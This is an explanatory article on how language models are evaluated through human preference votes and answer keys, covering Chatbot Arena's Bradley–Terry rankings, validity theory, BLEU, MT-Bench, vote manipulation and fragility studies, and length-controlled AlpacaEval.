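# Human preference and correct answers as standards for evaluating language models

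## What preference votes and answer keys measure

People who build, buy or study language models commonly compare them in one of two ways. They ask people which model's answers they prefer, or they check the answers against a record of what is correct. The two standards often favour the same models, and the case for the validity of many evaluations rests on their agreement with human preferences. How much that agreement proves depends on what a preference measures.

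Suppose a user asks two models for the price of an $80 jacket after a 25% reduction and then a further 20% off at the till. Model A praises the question, sets out three numbered steps, adds the discounts together to make 45%, and concludes in bold type that the price is $44. Model B replies only "$48", which is right, because the 20% comes off the reduced price of $60. A voter who does not redo the arithmetic may well choose A, and the vote would record only that A beat B, not why. Under an answer key of "48", A scores zero and B scores one, however curt its reply. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found such votes on Arena, a public site (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Users there had chosen wrong answers to questions about discount rates, taxes and square roots.

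Human preference here means a person's choice of the better of two or more answers, usually made without instructions on what "better" means. Ground truth is a fact about whether an answer is correct, regardless of who likes it. An answer key is the recorded set of correct answers to a test. Its writer can make mistakes, so the key is only evidence of ground truth. A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer. For example, a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected output, and a proof checker checks each step of a formal proof. Verifiers suit tasks with many acceptable solutions, such as programming, where no key could list every correct answer.

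Many questions have no ground truth, and for others the ground truth doesn't settle which of two answers is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the voting site, reproduces a multiple-choice biology question that two models answered correctly. One gave only the phrase "an alternation of generations", and the other also explained it. An answer key would score them equally and miss a real difference that a vote captures, though a student in a hurry and a student revising for an exam might vote for different answers. Another of the paper's examples, a request for the critical elements of a "product mindset" for startup founders, could hardly have an answer key.

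*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places labelling tasks on a scale. At one end are tasks like counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, where disagreement means somebody has made an error. At the other end are tasks like identifying sexist language, where people draw on their own experience and beliefs, and their disagreement is information about them. A public voting site collects questions from across this scale and offers the same voting buttons for all of them. *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of over 12,000 votes on models that search the web, explicitly treats a vote as a sign of the user's personal preference and does not treat the winning answer as objectively correct.

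Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations along two dimensions: where the questions come from and what decides the score.

| | Ground truth decides | Human preference, or an approximation of it, decides |
|---|---|---|
| Static questions | MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM-8K | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Live questions | Codeforces weekly contests | Chatbot Arena |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, HellaSwag has models pick the most likely continuation of a passage, and GSM-8K contains grade-school word problems. Codeforces is a programming site that publishes new contest problems. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval give each model a fixed list of open-ended questions and use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to approximate human judgment. New questions protect an evaluation from models that saw the test during training, but whether its score reflects correctness or appeal depends on how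 the answers are judged.

Benchmarks, the standardised tests for models, use answer keys far more often than human ratings. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Exact matching against a key played some part in the scoring of 81.3% of them, human ratings in 13.0%, and a language model acting as judge in 17.1%.

### How votes become scores

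A pile of votes between pairs of models is not yet a ranking, because some models have faced stronger opponents than others. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives every competitor a single strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 0.5 in strength gives the stronger model a 62% chance. Analysts estimate the strengths by finding the values that make the observed votes as probable as possible. Predictions depend only on the gaps between strengths, so analysts can add the same number to every strength and choose a convenient scale. *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of models as data-science assistants built from 2,038 votes, centres its ratings on 1500 and uses a scale constant of 400.

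On the customary scale, taken from chess's Elo ratings, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The higher-rated model's expected share of the votes is then 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). For a 100-point gap, this is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes. A 20-point gap gives only 53%, so two models can be several places apart on a leaderboard even when users split almost evenly between them.

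The formula also assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at two to one, A should beat C at four to one, or in 80% of votes, even if nobody has ever compared A with C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. The paper attributes this to near-copies differing in only a few details, which then settle the comparison. The effect matters to developers checking whether a new version improves on the old one, but much less to leaderboard readers, because correcting for it barely changed the order of the models.

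Even if they fit the votes perfectly, Bradley–Terry ratings are relative. They measure how often a model should beat its rivals, whereas a score of 70% on an exam is the share of questions the model got right. If every model on a voting site began to make twice as many factual errors and users noticed none of them, the ratings could stay the same. Two wrong answers to the jacket question would still produce a winner if the user found one more convincing. Arena has a "both are bad" button that records dissatisfaction with the pair, but Jung and colleagues group those votes with ties in their analysis of 135,634 votes. Together, the two make up 27.5% of the total.

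### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have worked for a century on tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, and people who evaluate language models have borrowed their vocabulary.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Single votes can be unreliable. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts in the Arena data that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there". The models' replies often barely differed, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of arbitrary choice. A ranking based on thousands of votes can still be reliable even if many of them are arbitrary, because arbitrary choices tend to cancel out.

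Repeatable results can still fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA, who wanted to classify television programmes by violence, concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted. The raters were consistently applying definitions that did not match what people mean by violence.

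Validity concerns this second kind of failure. Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure agrees with an accepted outside standard, called the criterion. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that researchers can check against psychiatrists' diagnoses. The paper proposes a model's accuracy on real patients' cases as the criterion for a benchmark of medical exam questions. If exam scores predict that accuracy, the benchmark has criterion validity for diagnosis.

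Construct validity is how well a measure captures the quality it is said to measure. The term comes from work in the early 1950s, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They wrote that when no single criterion for a quality is good enough, an investigator has to assemble several kinds of evidence. The measure should correlate with other measures of the same quality, and not with things the quality does not involve. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies these ideas to AI evaluation, calls these convergent and discriminant evidence. For a voting score put forward as a measure of correctness, convergent evidence would be a match with exam results, and discriminant evidence would be a finding that answers gain no votes for length or formatting alone.

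The two kinds of validity can differ when the criterion itself is doubtful. Cronbach and Meehl write that "in some situations the criterion is no more valid than the test". They describe a drawing test meant to reveal "compulsive rigidity", with psychiatrists' ratings of the trait as the criterion. One psychiatrist, asked to explain a rating, mentions that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That may be no better a sign of rigidity than the drawing test. If the test and the ratings correlate, we can safely conclude only that they share some factor, which the correlation alone cannot identify. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) write that comparing several human and machine judges raises confidence in a finding but "does not prove that any one judge is valid".

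The same reasoning applies to a benchmark shown to rank models as Arena voters do. This agreement is good evidence that the benchmark predicts votes, and little more is needed to support using it to tell which model users will like. Claiming that it measures reasoning or accuracy requires separate evidence that voters reward those qualities. In the jacket example, a benchmark that scored A higher would agree with the voter but favor the answer with the wrong price.

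Human judgement can still be a good place to start. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the idea of temperature began with objects that felt hotter or colder to the touch, and that people first trusted the thermometer because its readings agreed with those sensations. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale won acceptance in a similar way, because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions, and psychologists later came to trust the score over the teacher. People came to trust the thermometer over touch because of further evidence: different observers read the same value, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and a physical theory explained why mercury expands. An evaluation that matches human votes has the initial agreement with human judgement, but further evidence of this kind is a separate step.

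Construct validity is also a concern for answer keys. A key can settle whether a model solved a problem, but people usually draw broader conclusions from test scores. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object to claims of general reasoning ability that rest on narrow sets of exam questions. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers based on that paper, argues, for example, that solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems does not by itself establish expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also requires common sense and adaptability. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with some evidence of construct validity.

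A sound answer key reliably shows whether each answer is correct, but it is doubtful how well the test results reflect the wider ability. Votes on users' own questions may cover material closer to everyday use, though it is uncertain what quality makes voters prefer one answer over another.

### Agreement on single answers and on whole rankings

Researchers who compare two evaluators, say a voter and an expert, have several ways to express how well they match.

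The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It can mislead because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. In *Search Arena*, experts and users agreed on 68% of a small sample of comparisons, excluding ties. Guessing would have given 50%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.36.

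The correction for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Jung and colleagues report a case, unrelated to voting, in which two ways of sorting prompts into two groups agreed on 86% of the prompts, for a kappa of 0.71. Suppose two voters each choose the same strong model in 90% of comparisons. If they picked at random in that proportion, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement rate of 86% gives a kappa of only 0.22. Kraus and Kroll therefore advise researchers to report kappa or a related statistic instead of the raw percentage.

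Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they put the models in the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Jung and colleagues used it to compare the overall Arena ranking with rankings for single topics. The correlation was above 0.93 for questions about home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. In the latter topic, three Claude models from Anthropic ranked in the top five, though none was in the overall top twenty.

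A judge's agreement with individual human votes can differ widely from the correlation between their rankings. For example, four models might each compete against the same baseline model and win 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of human votes. A judge, either a person or another language model, then assesses the same pairs and matches each human vote with probability 0.7, whatever the answers contain. If a model's true share of votes is *w*, the judge reports a win either by matching a human win (0.7*w*) or by contradicting a human loss (0.3 × (1 − *w*)), for a total of 0.3 + 0.4*w*. The judge therefore reports win rates of 62%, 54%, 46% and 38%. These put the models in the same order as the human votes, so the Spearman correlation is 1, although the judge disagrees with three human votes in ten.

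Random errors move all the win rates towards 50% without changing their order, but errors that depend on content can change it. Suppose a second judge treats models A, B and D as before but favors the style of model C. It agrees with every vote that C won and turns half of C's losses into wins. C lost 60% of its votes, so the judge is wrong on 30% of them, the same error rate as for the other models.

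| | Human votes | Judge with random errors | Judge with a weakness for C's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 62% | 62% |
| Model B | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Model C | 40% | 46% | 70% |
| Model D | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| Agreement on single votes | – | 70% | 70% |
| Spearman correlation with human votes | – | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Both judges agree with 70% of the votes, but one reproduces the human ranking while the other moves the third-best model to first place. An agreement rate therefore can't establish whether a ranking is sound without some knowledge of where the errors fall. A high correlation between rankings is little reason to trust any single verdict. It is also weak evidence when the models are few or very unequal in strength. Two unrelated rankings of four models, for example, have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical.

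The same calculation applies if voters replace the judge and ground truth replaces the votes. If voters misjudged correctness only at random, and were right more often than not, enough votes would still rank models by correctness. If their mistakes are biased towards a style that some models use more than others, more votes make the wrong ranking more precise. Chiang and colleagues publish confidence intervals that estimate the random part of the error in their scores. More votes narrow these intervals without reducing the bias.

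### BLEU and the habit of validating by correlation

Researchers were defending cheap measures by their correlation with human opinion before chatbots existed. Human assessment of machine translation was slow and expensive, so in 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed an automatic score called BLEU. It counts how many words and short phrases a machine's translation shares with translations by people. The argument for BLEU was that its scores correlated with human ratings of translations, even though shared wording is not the same as quality. Researchers adopted it widely and soon applied it to other systems that produce text.

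*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter likened BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which doctors may use to judge an AIDS drug before they know whether patients live longer. A surrogate is useful only if it reliably predicts the outcome that matters. Reiter took his thresholds from medical practice, calling correlations of 0.85 or more high and those from 0.70 to 0.85 medium. The correlations were mostly medium or high only when BLEU was used to compare whole translation systems. They were poor for single translated texts, much as a judge that makes random errors can rank models well while misjudging many answers. They were also poor for systems that generate text from data or other input instead of translating it.

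The correlation between BLEU scores and human judgments also varied within translation. At a yearly competition between translation systems, the correlation for German into English news was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English into German it was −0.43 in 2009, which means systems with higher BLEU scores tended to rank lower with human assessors. Reiter concluded that a correlation found in one setting is of little use for predicting the correlation in another. He still recommended BLEU to developers of translation systems as a quick way to discard bad ideas, but advised against using it as the main evidence that a method works.

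Only one of the 34 papers in his review compared whole systems' BLEU scores with people's performance on a task, and it found only low or negative correlations. In every paper, the human judgments came from paid raters, crowdworkers or the researchers themselves, working in artificial conditions rather than using a system for their own purposes.

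## Chatbot Arena and the case for asking users

Chatbot Arena lets users ask chatbots their own questions and judge the answers. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, opened the site in spring 2023, when new chatbots were appearing every few weeks and scores on the usual benchmarks were a poor guide to which ones people would want to use.

The mismatch was clearest between a base model and its chat-tuned version. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further on conversations or people's ratings so that it answers a request instead of continuing it. Users strongly prefer the chat-tuned version, yet MMLU scores may barely change. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA, a base model from Meta, with Vicuna, a chat model they had trained from it. The number in each model's name is its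 size in billions of parameters.

| Model | MMLU (% correct) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained on 3,000 conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-13B | 52.1 | 6.39 |

GPT-4 assigned the MT-Bench grades. Training on three thousand conversations more than doubled the smaller model's grade and added two points to its MMLU score. LLaMA-13B scored almost ten points higher on MMLU than the resulting Vicuna model, but its MT-Bench grade was less than half as high. Zheng and colleagues wrote that this small amount of training teaches a model "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)", so some of what MMLU did not measure was presentation.

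Preference also partly reflected usefulness. The researchers gave LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and both replied that the money supply increases. They then asked how this affects daily life, with three examples. LLaMA repeated "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations. Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4, as judge, called its answer relevant and accurate. Almost anyone would prefer Vicuna's answer. But it also said that the bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down, so a voter could sensibly choose it and still come away with a false belief about mortgages.

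### MT-Bench and its human judges

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench to measure what MMLU left out. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, coding and reasoning. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, the model must find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and then find an x for which f(x) is zero. Since f(2) is zero, the answer to the first turn also provides an answer to the second. Questions like this one have correct answers, but Zheng and colleagues still collected preferences on them.

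The researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models, and collected about 3,000 votes. They also used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model asked to grade or compare other models' answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers recorded a tie if it did not pick the same answer both times.

| First-turn answers | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
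|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people more than they agreed with one another, as would a judge that always sided with the majority. If 90% of people prefer one answer, such a judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree 82% of the time.

These were good results for 2023, and they persuaded many researchers that a model could stand in for human voters. The 85% covers only the 859 comparisons, out of 1,343, in which neither judge recorded a tie. It also depends on which models were compared, since agreement ran from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models included both LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so some pairs were very unequal. A judge that agrees with voters can also still be wrong. GPT-4 misgraded some answers to mathematics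 problems that it could solve by itself.

In a side experiment in the same study, the researchers showed labellers GPT-4's reasoning when their choices differed from GPT-4's. The labellers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those changes may have corrected an oversight, but others suggest that the labeller did not hold the original choice firmly.

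### From a prompt to a ranking

Arena users write their own prompts, whereas MT-Bench uses a fixed set of questions. The site picks two models, which reply side by side under the labels A and B. The user can keep talking to both until one seems better, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The only guidance in Arena's *How It Works* is to decide "which answer best fits your needs". According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not affect the ranking, and the founders also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model's or a company's name.

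Chiang and colleagues designed the site's pairing rule to favour pairs of models whose result is still uncertain, since another vote on a pair with a clear result adds little. In their simulation, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. Arena fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Because that model does not allow for ties, Arena counted each win or loss as two matches with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss.

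By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. English accounted for 77% of the conversations. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only about 1% of the prompts. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. A ranking over all topics therefore depends on what users ask, and the two models would look nearly equal if most users asked for film recommendations.

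### Checking the crowd against experts

Chiang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary users vote as careful judges would. They drew 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged these battles again without knowing which model was which. The students were told to check facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

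| GPT-4-Turbo against | User and expert 1 | User and expert 2 | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The paper concludes that the votes are of decent quality. It attributes the experts' disagreements with each other mostly to prompts without a ground truth, where either answer could be defended, and the extra disagreement between users and experts mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

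The agreement rates somewhat overstate the users' reliability, because one model was so much stronger. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the users' votes and 87% to 89% of the experts'. Two people who favoured it that often, but otherwise chose at random, would agree on roughly 73% to 75% of the battles. The users did hardly better, agreeing with the two experts on 73% and 78%. The experts would have agreed with each other on about 79% by chance, but agreed on 90%. When GPT-4-Turbo faced GPT-3.5-Turbo, the users did better, agreeing with the experts on 74% and 83%, compared with about 67% and 71% by chance. These estimates assume there were no ties, and the users would compare more favourably with chance if there were many.

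Users and experts did agree on which model was better in these two match-ups, and by roughly how much. So the check supports the overall results far more than it supports any single vote. It doesn't show whether users can rank models of nearly equal strength, as the top of a leaderboard requires.

### The case for satisfaction

The best argument for preference votes is that people ask for things that have no answer key, such as a travel itinerary or a retirement speech. Anyone who wrote an answer key for these would only be recording their own taste. The person who asked knows whether the speech should be funny, how long it can run, and whether the audience will get the joke, while an expert grading it afterwards has to guess. For such requests, the user's preference may be what the evaluation is meant to measure, in which case the evaluation needs no other criterion.

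Asking users also has practical advantages. They keep supplying new questions, which models are unlikely to have memorised. Because they compare answers instead of marking them out of ten, the site does not have to teach thousands of people a grading scale.

Chiang and colleagues made a more ambitious claim on a slide for a machine-learning conference in 2024, calling human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". An end-to-end test judges a product by what it does for its user, regardless of how well its parts perform separately. A chatbot may know the law and reason soundly but qualify its answer so heavily that nobody can use it. Users would notice that fault, which an exam would miss. Arena makes a similar case for its choice of judges in its *FAQ*, arguing that evaluations should reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion".

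The case for asking users is persuasive when the purpose of a request is to please the user. For other requests, it relies on the user to notice whether an answer is right. In the founders' slide, a voter reviews two answers, finds that one has misinterpreted the question, and picks the other, which the slide labels "Correct, well organized". But the shopper who wrongly expects to pay $44 for the jacket is also satisfied until they reach the till. A vote records the user's satisfaction on reading an answer, often before they have acted on it. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged other limits: their voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, chat prompts may not resemble specialised professional use, and the votes measured helpfulness but not safety.

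### Careless votes and fragile rankings

Even where preference is the right standard, votes have to reflect what voters prefer. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) considers voters who don't care, cheat, or can't decide.

To imitate the first group, Zhao and colleagues took a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes, treated its ranking of 64 models as the truth, and gave a share of the votes random outcomes. With 10% of votes random, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed at 21st. A move of five places may make little practical difference, because all three models were in the middle of the table, where neighbours can have almost the same score. Zhao and colleagues reported the changes in rank but not in score. They also say that nobody knows what share of Arena's voters is careless.

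Cheating moved the models further in the ranking, because the false votes all favoured the target model. When 10% of the votes went to the target regardless of merit, Mistral-7B rose from 36th to 29th. A cheater must first identify which model wrote an anonymous answer, and the researchers' detector was right at least 91% of the time for each of the three models. It used the models' internal probabilities, which a developer promoting its own model would have. In October 2024 the researchers also got a program past Arena's bot checks and submitted 100 queries, voting only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

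To study undecided voters, Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates, gave them unlimited time, and had them compare answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" on reasoning, organisation and three other qualities. Agreement was poor, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges) ranging from −0.12 to 0.27. Four people are a small sample, but they were trying hard and still disagreed, which makes it difficult to identify careless voters by their disagreement with the rest. Zhao and colleagues do not regard such arbitrary votes as worthless. If two models serve people equally well on such questions, split votes accurately reflect that.

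In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that mattered most, and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two moved a version of GPT-4 from second place to first. In both votes, it had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

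Upsets carry a lot of weight because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote shifts a language model's rating roughly in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a win counts for 0.05 in its favour and a loss counts for 0.95 against it, so one careless vote for the weaker model can cancel nineteen expected wins.

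The two votes decided the order of successive versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so that order meant little. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on professional basketball, where the winner of a game is a matter of fact, and removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. First place can therefore be fragile even when results are objective, and its fragility by itself is no evidence that voters are unreliable. MT-Bench's ranking was much more stable, and the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes before GPT-4 lost the lead. They suggest that this is because MT-Bench used expert voters and carefully written questions. But it also compared only six models, with wider gaps between them, which could explain much of the difference.

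In a follow-up, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) confirmed that a few well-chosen changes to the votes could change which model ranked first. On much the same Arena data, reversing three votes was enough. Changing up to 30 votes at random, however, barely affected the overall order of the models. They also applied a stricter test, in which a change in rank counted only if the challenger's confidence interval ended up entirely above that of the model it displaced. Meeting this test took 13 times as many changes on average, but it was still possible in several datasets. Ordinary noise therefore has little effect on the broad order of models, but a small lead at the top is not very reliable.

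### Rising standards and unstable preferences

Those studies analyze the combined votes without questioning individual ones. Other researchers have asked whether a person would vote the same way if shown the same answers again.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions had not changed, so any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The increase remained after they controlled for prompt difficulty, prompt language and changes to the site's design. It also appeared among votes from the same network address over time, the closest available proxy for an individual voter.

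Voters' choices between the two answers held steady, with no trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes in 2024. Chen and colleagues explain the extra rejections with a simple model in which a voter has a minimum standard and rejects both answers when the better one falls below it. This explanation alone doesn't determine how often the stronger model should win the remaining votes, because a higher standard also changes which pairs still get a winner. To explain the steady choices, they use the theory of comparative judgment. A person comparing two answers side by side doesn't need to keep a standard in mind, so a drifting standard should leave the choice largely unchanged.

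Arena's ranking rests on comparisons, which stayed stable while people's standards rose. This supports the founders' decision not to ask for absolute scores, but it weakens the case for satisfaction as the ultimate metric. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet users were no more satisfied by one measure, the share of votes for "both are bad", which was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

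*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether some recorded preferences exist at all. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on people's ratings or choices, so it depends on the same sort of judgement as Arena does. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences. A person does hold a constructed preference, but forms it on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so the answer may change with the wording or the day.

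The researchers searched two collections of human ratings for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

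Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters' inconsistencies in PluriHarms skewed in one direction, so averaging over many raters would not cancel them out. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. This is a fair objection to relying on averaging for judgements of harm, though it doesn't show that the consistent raters were right.

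It is less clear how far this applies to Arena. In both collections, people rated one item at a time, whereas Arena voters see two answers together. Single-item ratings also drifted in Chen and colleagues' data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their doubts apply most to contested questions and to prompts where people have no reason to prefer either answer. Arena has both, including the bare greetings that Jung and colleagues found in its data.

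### Safeguards and growth

Arena has several defences against bad votes. It runs bot detection, limits the number of votes per day from one network address, and removes repeated copies of the most common prompts. Chiang and colleagues also devised a statistical test that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 users who had typed nonsense or the same greeting over and over, and on 25 ordinary users. At its stricter setting, the test flagged 13 of the 25 users in the first group and one of the ordinary users.

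Arena has responded to the fragility of its rankings by showing how uncertain they are. In November 2025, it began publishing a "rank spread" beside each model's position, giving the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. Suppose model A's interval runs from 1494 to 1506, model B's from 1490 to 1502, and model C's from 1475 to 1485. A and B could each be first or second, while C can only be third. A reader who looks at the spread will see that A's lead over B is uncertain. This addresses most of what Huang and colleagues found, but they also found cases where a model lost its sole first place in a ranking based on such intervals after a few votes were removed.

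Arena had used the same reasoning against *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique best known for its objections to private testing on the site. One of its complaints was that the same model, submitted twice, could receive substantially different scores. Arena replied that the two scores, 1069 and 1054, each had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so the difference was no larger than chance would produce. Arena has also open-sourced its ranking code, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

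The site has grown since then. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million votes. In January 2026, LMArena shortened its name to Arena and reported 50 million votes since the previous May, including votes on images, video and web pages as well as text. By late June 2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every nine conversations. Some of the other conversations took place in a mode without voting, and in others the user left without choosing. Arena also reported annualised revenue of $100 million from selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies.

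## Benchmarks validated by their correlation with Arena

Collecting enough votes to rank a new model on Arena takes days, but its developer may want to compare dozens of versions in a week. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ranking one model by votes would cost about $2,936, at five cents a vote. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of running a model through an automatic benchmark at $10 to $20.

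By 2024, developers of cheap substitutes for Arena usually cited a high correlation with its ranking as evidence that their benchmarks measured the same thing. Researchers had defended BLEU in much the same way. People also came to treat Arena's ranking as a measure of more than popularity. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that it was widely regarded as a trustworthy indicator of a model's general capabilities.

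### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The tested model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a model could easily raise its win rate by writing more. The baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when the researchers told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

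Their remedy was to estimate how much length contributes to each verdict and then remove that part. They fitted this equation to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(*q* + *c* · tanh(*d* / *s*) + *k* · *h*)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. The model term *q* is the difference in general quality between the tested model and the baseline. In the length term, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the typical size of such differences, and *c* is how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. In the instruction term, *h* is the difficulty of the instruction and *k* is how much the effect of difficulty differs between the two models.

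Suppose a model is slightly worse than the baseline, with *q* = −0.4, but its answers are longer by one typical difference. If *c* is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. The sum is 0.21, and the model wins 55% of the time. Setting the length term to zero leaves a sum of −0.4, which gives a length-controlled win rate of 40%.

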